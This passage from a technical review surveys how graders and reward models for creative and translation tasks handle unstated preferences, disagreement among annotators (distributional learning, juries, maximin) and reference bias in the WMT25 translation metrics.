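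### Estimating the criteria nobody found

A gap could simply mean that the researchers missed some criteria. Spangher and colleagues searched in rounds, with language models proposing new criteria after seeing which texts the existing ones got wrong. They estimated what was still missing with a method that biologists use to count unseen species. If most of the animals in the latest catch are species already on record, few species remain to be found. If μ is the share of the last round's proposals that were new and G is the improvement in AUC from newly found criteria, the value of those still missing is at most about

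G × μ / (1 − μ)

For example, with a G of 0.01 and 40% new proposals, the missing criteria would add no more than 0.007. The estimate assumes that the search finds valuable criteria first. To test this, the researchers stopped each search early and compared the estimate with what later rounds found. It was sometimes too low after the first round or two, but held from the middle of the search onwards.

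For story upvotes, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the AUC levels off at about 0.668. A single missed criterion could close the gap only if it were worth at least 22 times as much as the best round of the search. For four other tasks, including one on humour, the estimated value of missing criteria was large enough to close the gap.

The trained model's lead could also come from cues unrelated to quality. As the researchers removed more of these cues from the story task, the model's AUC fell from 0.79 towards 0.73. If the criteria's AUC stayed at 0.668, their share would be 73% rather than 57%. Spangher and colleagues estimate the unexplained part at 34% to 43%, so the gap probably exists, but its size is uncertain.

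### What a rubric's favourite leaves out

When Spangher and colleagues had the predictors choose the best of several human texts, the trained model matched people's actual choice more often than the criteria did in 13 of 16 tasks. Its lead was 17 percentage points for predicting which papers others would cite, but only 6 for predicting story upvotes.

The researchers then looked at what happens when a grader selects AI outputs by stated criteria. For each prompt, language models wrote 18 stories, and the researchers added human-written ones. On average, the story the trained model scored highest ranked at the 70th percentile by the criteria, while the story that scored highest on the criteria ranked only at the 60th percentile by the trained model. Selecting by the criteria therefore sacrifices more of the unstated preference than selecting by the trained model sacrifices of the stated one.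 Part of this difference is built in, because the trained model's inputs include the criteria scores, which are the criteria-based predictor's only input. The researchers didn't train a policy on either score, and they had no human ratings of these stories.

For one prompt, about a necromancer, the written criteria gave the highest score to a scene between a master and an apprentice. Half of it was dialogue, and it got full marks for rising tension and payoff but zero for voice. The trained model gave its highest score to a first-person account without dialogue, whose marks on those three criteria were the reverse. Each method ranked the other's top story about tenth of 22. Voice was evidently one of the criteria, so the methods differed here in how much weight they gave it. Over all 7,236 generated stories, the trained model gave more weight than the criteria did to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity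 and voice.

### Which concepts models can pass on in words

A criterion such as "has a distinctive comic voice" is useful only if the grader understands it. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, devised a test of whether one model can convey such a concept to another. The first model labels texts according to an instruction, such as marking jokes that end with a surprise. The second is given only the texts and labels, and tries to write the instruction that produced them. The researchers then apply both instructions to new texts and measure how well the labels match.

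One study tested 1,270 concepts from creative and professional fields with 14 models of different sizes, and optimized the wording for each. As a standard, it used simple rules that code can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

| Result | Concepts | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Models already convey it about as well as the simple rules | 321 | A joke's set-up and punchline |
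| Larger models do better, with no limit in sight | 884 | Whether a story's invented world is coherent |
| Improvement levels off below the standard | 65 | A community's in-jokes |

The 65 concepts in the last group often depend on who wrote a text and for whom. Adding examples to the instruction barely improved results on these concepts, as did giving the second model 90 labelled texts instead of 30. GPT-5.6, which is much stronger than the original 14 models, did not bring any of them up to the standard either.

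The paper reports that people agree moderately or well on 76% of the concepts that models fail to convey. That is 28 of the 37 concepts for which the researchers found studies of human agreement, and they found no study for another 28. The result still suggests that many of these concepts are meaningful to people and not just vague.

Such criteria may still be useful in a reward. The first model labelled the 65 concepts as consistently as the others, but a second model had difficulty working out the rule. A policy in training doesn't need to state the rule, only to receive a higher reward when the quality is present. The test also doesn't measure whether the first model applied the concept correctly. If it marks every long joke as having a comic voice, the second model can recover that rule perfectly even though the rule is wrong.

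### Better rubrics and stronger graders

One possible objection to the study of preferences is that it tested mediocre rubrics. Spangher and colleagues took their criteria from automatic searches and a large collection of published guidelines, and they acknowledge that no expert wrote a rubric. An experienced fiction editor might well name qualities that the search missed. The evidence from medicine is mixed. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, giving the model a reference improved its rubrics by almost 4 points, which shows that expert knowledge helps. But rubrics written by physicians did no better than those the model wrote from a reference.

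A rubric can also fail when it is used for several audiences. Spangher and colleagues predicted which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit forums. One set of weights for all four gave an AUC of 0.61, while weighting the same criteria separately for each forum gave AUCs from 0.70 to 0.84. Some of what looked like unstated preference was disagreement between communities about which criteria matter. But separate weights made almost no difference in eight other tasks, including predicting story upvotes.

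Stronger graders help a little. On story upvotes, programs alone reached an AUC of 0.612. Adding criteria raised it to 0.619 when a small Llama model applied them and to 0.660 with Gemma-4-31B, the best grader tested. Switching to Gemma closed about a quarter of the gap between the small grader's result and the trained model's 0.792. On two tasks about answers to mathematics and programming questions, combining the judgements of seven graders added at most 0.005 to the result of the best single grader. The graders were open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the researchers excluded models that reason before answering. The best current models might do better, particularly on criteria like subtext that require careful reading.

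### Training on experts' reasoning

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, argue that better criteria can't solve the problem, because the parts of a story depend on each other. A character's psychology affects which events are plausible, and the events affect which tone is appropriate. Adding up separate scores ignores these connections. Zou and Xu had tried a rubric with six main qualities divided into smaller ones. Their annotators could tell that a paragraph didn't work as a whole, but often couldn't attribute the failure to any single item.

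The argument is plausible, but Spangher and colleagues' results count against part of it. When they combined the criteria scores using methods that can represent such connections, including neural networks, they predicted preferences no better than with a simple sum. If the scores for the parts miss something about the whole, combining them in a more complex way doesn't seem to recover it.

Zou and Xu instead trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 100 explanations of how experts reason. The explanations come from recorded conversations in which an interviewer asks a fiction expert to explain a judgement and keeps asking until the expert spells out the unstated steps. A typical explanation starts with a first impression, adds a consideration that changes it, and ends with a choice. Zou and Xu then tested whether the model had become better at telling the stronger option from the weaker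 one at 20 decision points in stories.

It improved by a moderate amount (p = 0.041), with no clear effect on 20 factual questions. But Zou and Xu tested seven stages of training and chose which one to report based on this same result. The p-value was below 0.05 at only one other stage, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

Nobody evaluated the trained model's writing. Zou and Xu argue that such an evaluation is unnecessary because a language model uses the same probabilities to assess a text as to write one. By that reasoning, training should have made passages from published fiction more probable, but it made both those passages and factual texts less probable. Zou and Xu attribute this to a general narrowing of the model's output, which would be a drawback for tasks with many valid outputs.

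Their definition of quality raises a further difficulty for such tasks. They consider a creative choice better the closer it is to being "uniquely determined" by the author's intention, the audience and reality, and worse if several alternatives would have served equally well. By this definition, if the coat story could end equally well with the sister opening the door or leaving it shut, either ending would be considered worse because the other was available.

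## Keeping the disagreement in the reward

Suppose the story about the borrowed coat has two versions: in one the sister opens the door, and in the other she leaves it shut. Half of a group of experienced editors rate the open-door version 9 out of 10 and the shut-door version 3, and the other half do the opposite. Both versions average 6, a score that no editor gave. A dull story that every editor rates 6 has the same average, so a policy trained on averages gets the same reward for the dull story as for either version.

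Some researchers therefore want the grader to predict who would approve of an output, or how widely opinions of it would vary. The developer still has to turn that prediction into a reward, but can choose how. A literary magazine might reward stories that some readers love, and a school might avoid stories that even one group of parents would hate. An average of people's opinions can't serve either purpose, because it doesn't show how those opinions differed.

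### Why annotators disagree

Averaging would be the right response if annotators disagreed mainly through carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the causes of disagreement in two sets of paired chatbot answers, with three to five annotators per pair. The annotators clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in the first set and 24% in the second. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted every cause that seemed to apply. Length and detail played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in the first set and 44% in the second, an unclear request in 20% and 22%, and taste, mostly in creative writing, in 14% and 22%. Errors that some annotators missed or took less seriously played a part in 14% and 24%.

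Most of the disagreement thus seems to come from real differences in what people want, though the share involving errors isn't small. The percentages are approximate, since the researchers agreed on the causes with a kappa of only about 0.59.

When language models act as judges, their verdicts mostly don't reflect such divisions. In the first set, a prompted model picked a winner in 73% of the pairs on which people agreed and 74% of those on which they disagreed, although it could have declared a tie. In the second set, the figures were 65% and 57%. On unclear requests, the model judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked the user for clarification. A policy trained on those scores would learn not to ask whether the teacher in "My teacher is nice" is a man or a woman, though someone translating the sentence into German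 might sensibly ask.

### What a reward model learns from a divided audience

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's example, most users of a college-advice chatbot are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model gives that information a low score, no matter how much low-income students need it.

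The paper also proves that Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda counts (here, an output's average chance of winning a comparison) if the data are unlimited and every pair is equally likely to be compared.

The paper's example has three options, which could be three stories. Of 100 judges, 60 give story A a 10 and 40 give it a 0. Ninety judges give story B a 3, and the other ten, who all dislike A, give it a 1. Everyone gives story C a 2. Sixty judges therefore prefer A to B, the same 60 prefer A to C, and 90 prefer B to C. If a story has a 50% chance against itself, the Borda counts are

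A: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ 0.57

B: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60

C: (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.33

The reward model ranks B first, even though A has by far the highest average and beats each of the others by a majority. B ranks above A only because B beats C more reliably than A does. Adding a weak story to the training data can therefore change which of the better stories ranks first.

It also gives judges a reason to lie. If eleven of the judges who favor A falsely said they preferred C to B, A would come first.

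Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks outputs by their average scores if judges' opinions vary in the same way for every output, as they might if people only made random slips. They also prove that when some outputs divide people more than others do, which is likely with bold writing, no method can reliably recover the averages from comparisons alone, however many there are.

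### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning replaces each output's single score with a range of scores. In one version, the reward model predicts an average μ and a spread σ for each output, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts the value in brackets into a probability, and 0 becomes 50%. Another version predicts a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores.

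A 60 to 40 vote between two outputs could mean that judges are divided or that they are nearly indifferent, and it takes votes on other pairs to tell which. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. Single scores can't fit these results, because they would have to place B well above C, and A would then beat C more often than it beats B. Giving A a wide spread of scores can fit them, because A's chances then depend mostly on who is judging and hardly at all on which output it is compared with.

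Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's comparisons, some of which favour the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the reward model which standard applied. Differences between texts accounted for 89% of the variation in predicted scores with helpfulness choices alone, 77% with harmlessness choices alone and only 53% with the mixture. The rest came from the spread within each text's predicted scores. The method had therefore detected that the data combined two standards. But the disagreement was partly artificial, because a language model had relabelled half the data so that the prompts wouldn't reveal the standard.

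They then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, so an answer had to satisfy even its harshest critics to score well. They tested this on 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of pairs. The model with the cautious scoring did so in 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower.

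Judging outputs by the bottom 1% of their scores makes sense for safety, but it would be a poor way to choose fiction because a policy trained this way would learn to write stories that nobody objects to. Story C wins by this measure with a 2, ahead of B with a 1 and A with a 0.

The original method did worse in a later test. When Zhang and colleagues used their two datasets to train the version with an average and a spread, it predicted annotators' choices only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 65% to 68% for ordinary Bradley-Terry models. Their own version, which also learns from ties and from how strongly annotators felt, was as accurate as the ordinary models and somewhat better at identifying disputes. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, it identified the disputed one 62% and 58% of the time, while the ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing. A version that predicted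 the full distribution of 1-to-5 ratings identified the disputed pair 65% of the time on the one dataset with such ratings.

An average and a spread also can't distinguish two opposing camps from opinions scattered evenly across the scale. Wang and colleagues' reward model can predict a distribution with several peaks, and does so more often for answers on which human raters are split. Comparisons alone don't determine the size of the spread, because doubling every average and every spread in the formula leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) supplements the comparisons with rough labels for individual answers, such as "good", "normal" and "bad".

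### Choosing a jury, or protecting the worst-served group

A developer who knows the intended readers may want to count only the ratings of people like them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) does this for judging whether online comments are toxic. Its model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, using the annotator's earlier ratings and details such as age and politics. The user then chooses the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for instance six women and six men. The program draws 100 juries that fit, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

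When 16 content moderators chose their own juries, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts differed from those of an ordinary classifier. The original annotators had also disagreed more about the comments whose verdicts differed. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a designer could use juries representing different artistic schools. Similarly, a publisher could choose a jury of poets for a verse translation, and a film company could choose a jury of subtitlers.

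Another option is to train the policy to better serve whichever group it serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until annotators stop changing groups. At each step of policy training, it finds the group whose reward model gives the policy the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that reward.

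The main experiments used GPT-4 in place of human annotators. With two groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy for the minority fell to 42%, worse than guessing. After training on that reward model, the policy beat its starting version 55% of the time by the majority's standards but only 45% by the minority's. With maximin training, the figures were 57.5% and 60%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons on only 50 prompts, so the minority's 15-point gain is more convincing than the majority's 2.5-point gain.

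Maximin training can also preserve variety, because it uses the policy's average over many outputs. One group of readers scored the two essays on "The Road Not Taken" 8 and 7, and the other scored them 2 and 9. A policy that maximizes the overall average always writes the second essay. The maximin policy writes the first one a quarter of the time, which gives both groups an average of 7.25.

The table shows the results of applying each rule to stories A, B and C. The jury is for a magazine whose readers resemble the 40 judges who dislike A.

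| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all judges | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | A |
| Ordinary comparisons (Borda count) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 | B |
| Average of the magazine's jury | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | B |
| Maximin (score from the least satisfied group) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | C |

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a formula that covers both the average and maximin. If s₁ to sₙ are the judges' scores, the combined score is

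w = ((s₁^(1−α) + … + sₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. A larger α gives low scores more weight, and as α approaches infinity, only the lowest score counts. At α = 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is 0 for A, about 2.7 for B and 2 for C. Depending on α, the same 100 judges' scores can therefore rank any of the three stories first.

Keeping the disagreement doesn't settle which output to reward. More data won't determine α, because α is a judgment about how much dissatisfied readers should count. But a developer who takes a plain average has also chosen a value for α, usually without discussing it. Gordon and colleagues worry that companies will blame the jury for unpopular decisions, and argue that they should publish the make-up of their juries and remain responsible for the results.

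### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues also distinguish three ways for a model to reflect a range of views. "Overton pluralism", named after the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable opinions, means presenting every reasonable answer. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. "Steerable pluralism" means taking a particular view on request. "Distributional pluralism" means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would.

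An Overton-pluralistic model would set out both common readings of Frost's poem in one essay, and a steerable model would defend whichever one the user asked for. A distributional model would write essays for each reading in proportion to its popularity. If Orr is right that almost everyone gets the poem wrong, most of the distributional model's essays would be wrong too.

The Overton aim suits essays and advice better than translations or stories. A German translation of "My teacher is nice" has to use either *Lehrer* or *Lehrerin*, and the sister in a story can't both open the door and leave it shut. A model could still offer several versions of the translation or story. Sorensen and colleagues warn that presenting many views may also create false balance by making a weakly supported view look as strong as the others.

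A grader that scores one output at a time can't reward the distributional aim, because whether another essay with the popular reading helps depends on how many the policy already writes. Standard training seems to work against this aim. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in the US, using a distance measure that is 0 when the two distributions are identical. For Google's Gemma model, the distance rose from 0.36 before training on human preferences and similar data to 0.52 afterwards.

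### Reward models and stated preferences

Steering a policy requires a grader whose scores change when the user wants something different. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether the scores of 24 reward models change in this way. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. The language models then wrote four versions of the request, each meant to suit only one response. For a question about armed robbery, the versions include a request for a precise legal definition and a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers.

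The best grader, a large prompted model, picked the intended response only 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2 did almost as well overall but scored only 45% on writing tasks. Both models were sensitive to phrasing. When Zhou and Li reworded a request without changing its meaning, Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings 58% of the time, and the large prompted model did so 16% of the time.

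Language models wrote all the requests and responses, so real users' preferences might produce different results. But the requests stated what the user wanted, which should make the task easier than inferring a reader's taste. So a developer who wants comic and sad versions of a story can't assume that adding "make it sad" to the prompt will make the grader reward the sad one.

### Training a policy to keep several views

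Several projects in 2026 have tried to train these kinds of pluralism directly. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) aims at the distributional kind. The developer chooses an issue with two opposing sides and decides how often the policy's answers should fall at each point on a scale between them. During training, the policy writes several answers to each relevant prompt, and a language model places them on the scale. The policy receives a penalty if the distribution of its answers differs from the target.

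In a preliminary test, the policy could learn to score well with a reward model while keeping the chosen spread of views. But that reward model favoured one side of a different issue from the one on which the researchers wanted to preserve variety. The harder case is a reward model that gives low scores to a view the developer wants to keep, as a grader that favours happy endings might do with the shut-door ending.

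*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present a range of reasonable views, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarize their answers. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026) trains a policy to report which beliefs exist in a population, how common each is, and what the people who hold it would choose. Such a model could also be a useful grader, because it would link each predicted preference to a reason.

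*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies models trained repeatedly on a selection of their own outputs. Selecting with several rewards preserved more variety than selecting with one. But in an experiment with images, scores on a given reward stayed varied mainly when that reward was used in the selection. So a developer would have to know in advance which differences are worth keeping.

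### Cost, crude groups and careless labels

Keeping the disagreement can require many judgements. Gordon and colleagues' data contain five ratings for each of 107,620 comments. Finding five qualified readers for each of thousands of poems would be much harder. Gordon and colleagues' model also learns from similar annotators, so one person may need to rate only about 20 comments. Some developers already have the individual judgements. The two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied had several annotators per pair from the start, but the original releases included only the combined labels. Distributional preference learning can use ordinary comparisons that don't identify the annotator, while juries and MaxMin-RLHF need records of which choices came from the same person.

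Groups are also a crude substitute for individual views. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, Gordon and colleagues' ordinary classifier predicted individual annotators' ratings with an average error of 0.90. Adding the annotator's groups as an input reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding the annotator's identity reduced it to 0.61, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The verdict of a jury with three poets may therefore depend heavily on which poets are chosen. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid labels such as "poet" by grouping people according to their choices. But their simulated annotators came from two groups, and they told the method to look for two, whereas real readers may not fall into such clear groups.

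Careless labels are a more serious problem, because none of these methods can reliably distinguish an oversight from an opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues' definition of hidden context deliberately includes irrational and inconsistent choices. Scores may vary widely because a story is daring, or because half the judges missed an error in a translation. If ten of 100 judges skim the French and accept "Monday" for *vendredi*, a distributional reward model will record a minority preference for Monday. Maximin training is especially vulnerable, since even a tiny group can determine the next update if its reward is the lowest. Developers can reduce the risk by first removing outputs with clear errors and by asking dissenting judges for their reasons. Judges who learn that *vendredi* means Friday will presumably change their vote, while an editor who prefers the shut door can explain why and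 keep that preference.

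## What translation metrics show about relying on one expert's version

An expert's translation can make grading more accurate, for example by showing a careless judge that *vendredi* means Friday. It can also cause reference bias, where the judge might mark down "They postponed the meeting to Friday" because the expert wrote "The meeting was put off until Friday". Translation is the best field for comparing these effects because its researchers have spent decades checking automatic graders against people's judgments of the same outputs.

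### Judges who see a reference

A reference translation may bias even human annotators. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) gave several groups of annotators the same machine translations from Chinese but showed the groups different references. Annotators who saw the same reference agreed with each other more than those who saw different ones. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biased the scores.

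Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) disputed this in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They identified possible errors in the earlier analysis, ran a new test with quality checks on crowd workers, and found no significant evidence of bias. The evidence about people is divided. Even if people can ignore harmless differences from a reference, that is little evidence that a formula like BLEU can.

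*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) re-examined claims that machines had caught up with human translators in three language directions. It identified three possible problems with the original evaluation: the use of a reference, evaluators with limited skill in translation, and too little surrounding text. A new evaluation addressed all three and supported only the claim of parity from English into German. Because the problems were addressed together, the result doesn't show how much the reference alone had mattered.

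In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) studied the reference translations that metrics rely on. Translators tend to follow the structure of the source, which gives their work a recognizable style called translationese. For example, "The meeting has been postponed to Friday" follows its French source almost word for word. If it is the reference, a literal machine translation will match it closely, but a freer one such as "They've pushed the meeting back to Friday" will not.

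In one study, linguists reworded existing German references as much as they could. With the reworded references, metrics agreed better with human rankings of the systems in the 2019 WMT evaluation, and this included metrics that compare meanings. A likely reason is that literal translations no longer score well just by matching predictable phrases, so the remaining matches depend more on content. Giving BLEU several references at once didn't improve its agreement with human rankings for high-quality translations, probably because an output could still match the most predictable reference.

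### The 2025 results

The largest recent test with independent human references is the 2025 round of WMT. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 graders and 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 translation systems for each pair. Professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of the pairs. For the other two, English to Italian and English to Maasai, graders had the source text but no reference. Annotators scored the translations using Error Span Annotation (ESA) for 14 pairs and Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) for two pairs.

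The organizers chose difficult source texts and kept them in long, paragraph-like passages. People judged only the half of the passages that the systems translated most differently, so the results are especially relevant to tasks with several valid outputs.

One measure shows how well a grader ranks whole translation systems. For each pair of systems, a statistical test turns the human scores into a p-value. In a one-sided test, this is close to 0 if the first system is clearly better, close to 1 if the second is, and about 0.5 if the scores can't separate them. The same test on the grader's scores gives a second p-value, and

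agreement = 1 − |p from human scores − p from the grader's scores|

If people clearly prefer the first system (0.02) and the grader's scores barely favor it (0.42), the agreement for that pair is 0.6. The final figure is the average agreement over all pairs of systems.

The other measure checks how a grader ranks two translations of the same passage. The grader is right if its ranking matches the annotator's, or if both scored the translations as equal. Small gaps between a grader's scores can count as ties, using the threshold that gives it the highest score on this measure. This is closer to what a reward has to do, since GRPO also compares outputs for the same prompt.

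The table gives averages for the 14 pairs with references.

| Grader | Uses a reference | Ranking systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| MetricX-25 | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
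| TASER | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4, prompted | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Sentinel-cand | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |

The top three metrics for grading single passages all compare the output with a reference, and none was trained on human scores. YiSi-1 compares embeddings, as BERTScore does, but gives rare words more weight, so "Friday" should count for more than "was". chrF is a formula that counts only shared sequences of characters. Trained metrics such as COMET-22 had led in recent years, and the organizers call it surprising that they did worse here. Language models were the best at ranking translation systems, but most did poorly on single passages.

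Comparing the same grader with and without a reference is more informative than comparing different graders. On single passages, adding a reference improved MetricX-25 by 0.015 and TASER, which uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3, by 0.050. It also made both better at ranking translation systems. On average, one expert's version made these graders more accurate, even on passages that systems had translated in very different ways.

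But no grader was very accurate on single passages. Even YiSi-1 was wrong about 44% of pairs. Sentinel-cand, which the organizers included as a check, scores a translation without the source or a reference. It can't detect that "The meeting was put off until Monday" has the wrong day, yet it scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1.

Small BLEU differences between whole systems are also weak evidence that human scores differ. Lavie and colleagues estimate that when one system leads another by 0.87 BLEU points, the difference in BLEU has an 80% chance of being statistically significant. They estimate that the lead must reach 3.0 points for an 80% chance that BLEU's ranking of the two systems matches a significant difference in the human scores.

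### Ties and the language models' low scores

Oddly, Claude 4 was among the best graders for whole systems but among the worst for single passages. Lavie and colleagues got almost the same results with a simpler measure for ranking systems, so the choice of measure doesn't explain why the simple metrics did so well. They suggest other possible causes, including the long and difficult texts, the smaller number of passages and the wider range of languages, but leave the question open.

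Ties probably explain part of the language models' low accuracy. Sentinel-src, another of the organizers' checks, scores a translation from the source text alone, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score. It can be right only when the annotator's scores are also equal. It was right on 19.3% of pairs, so about that share must have been ties. A grader that guessed at random and never declared a tie would be right on half of the rest, or about 40% of all pairs, while Claude 4 was right on only 35%.

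The grader probably gave many translations the same score, since one that ranks systems so well can hardly be worse than guessing at judging their translations. If an annotator gives two versions 85 and 83 and the language model gives both 85, the measure counts an error. BLEU and chrF seldom produce exactly equal scores, so they can get the order right by chance. The results for the two language pairs without references fit this explanation. The same reasoning implies that annotators tied on about 33% of translation pairs there, and Claude 4's score rose to 0.419. The languages were also different, so this isn't proof.

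If ties cause the low scores, those scores are a less serious criticism of language models as graders. A developer may want equal rewards for translations scored 85 and 83 when both are valid, but equal rewards are a problem if the two-point gap reflects a real difference in quality.

### Systems tuned on a metric

Some developers train their translation systems on the same metrics later used to evaluate them, as Google did with TranslateGemma and MetricX. Lavie and colleagues therefore ranked the systems again, including only those unlikely to have been trained this way, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

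| Grader | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| MetricX-25 with a reference | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| MetricX-25 without | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| TASER with a reference | 0.846 | 0.840 |
| TASER without | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |

COMET-22 gained about 0.06, and its gap to chrF shrank from 0.080 to 0.016. So COMET-22's poor result came much more from the systems it was scoring than from any general advantage of counting characters. The result for chrF, which few developers now train on, hardly changed. Sentinel-cand gained the most. Its only input is the finished translation, so the tuned systems were probably producing text that this kind of network scores highly, whether or not it matches the source.

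With MetricX-25 and TASER, the reference helped mainly in ranking systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics. It improved MetricX-25's ranking of all the systems by 0.046, but by only 0.002 without the tuned ones. For TASER, the improvement fell from 0.013 to 0.004. This is a strong argument for including references in a reward, because training always tunes the policy on the grader's scores.

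The older metrics don't follow this pattern. COMET-22 uses a reference and CometKiwi doesn't, and the gap between them grew from 0.18 to 0.22. They are separate models, though, so the reference may not be the only reason. The organizers also had to infer which systems had been tuned, and they didn't repeat the test for single passages, so tuning may not explain the simple metrics' lead there.

### When the expert's version isn't the best one

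In the same evaluation, annotators also scored the references, which were professional translations, as if they came from another translation system. In five language pairs, including English to Estonian and English to Icelandic, the reference alone ranked first. But in three others, at least eight systems ranked above it: the reference placed 9th to 11th of 19 from English into Russian, 11th to 13th of 19 from English into Chinese, and 9th to 12th of 21 from Czech into German.

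Lavie and colleagues compared how accurately each grader ranked systems in the two groups of language pairs. The table shows the change in accuracy from the five pairs with the best references to the three with poor ones.

| Grader | Uses a reference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | yes | −0.151 |
| BERTScore | yes | −0.148 |
| COMET-22 | yes | −0.043 |
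| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.030 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | no | +0.178 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | no | +0.199 |

The graders that depend most on matching the reference lost about 0.15, as one would expect if they penalized good translations for differing from a mediocre reference. COMET-22 lost much less, which may be because it also uses the source text and was trained on human scores.

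The references can't explain the gains of the reference-free graders, which don't use them. The gains may instead come from the difference in languages between the two groups. Small language models were probably trained on far more Russian, Chinese and German than Estonian or Icelandic, so they may grade the first three better. GPT-4.1's small loss roughly indicates how much switching languages affects a strong grader. Subtracting it from the simple metrics' loss leaves about 0.12 that could be due to the references, though this estimate is crude because it is based on only eight language pairs.

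These tests help explain why the simple metrics did so well overall. Most of the references were good enough to be useful, and tuning a system on trained metrics doesn't easily inflate its score under a fixed formula. Long passages may also have helped, because they contain many names, numbers and other words that any correct translation must share. But the version closest to the reference isn't necessarily the best, since automatic correction systems in another part of the evaluation often improved a translation while moving it further from the reference.

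When a policy already translates better than the reference, the reward can favor worse translations. The same problem may have occurred in Li and colleagues' experiments, where training good models on likeness to references from Reddit made them worse. A developer can check for this problem by having judges score the references together with the policy's outputs before training.

Leaving out the reference is also risky. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested three trained reference-free metrics on 25,824 translations from the 2025 evaluation. The metrics agreed with people's preferences in only 56% to 58% of pairs. One of them, xCOMET, also marks errors. It marked an average of 6.77 per paragraph, compared with 0.72 for a human annotator. For Chinese and Japanese, it marked about 40 times as many as a human did. A reward based on those marks would penalize many things that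 people accept.

A reference can also help graders catch mistakes that have little to do with wording. When translating English into Serbian, some systems used Latin script although the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues used F1 to measure how well graders detected Serbian translations with an ESA score below 10. TASER scored 56% with the reference and 23% without it. But Claude 4 scored 73% without a reference, while chrF scored 17% with one. A second human annotator scored 86%.

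### The 2026 results

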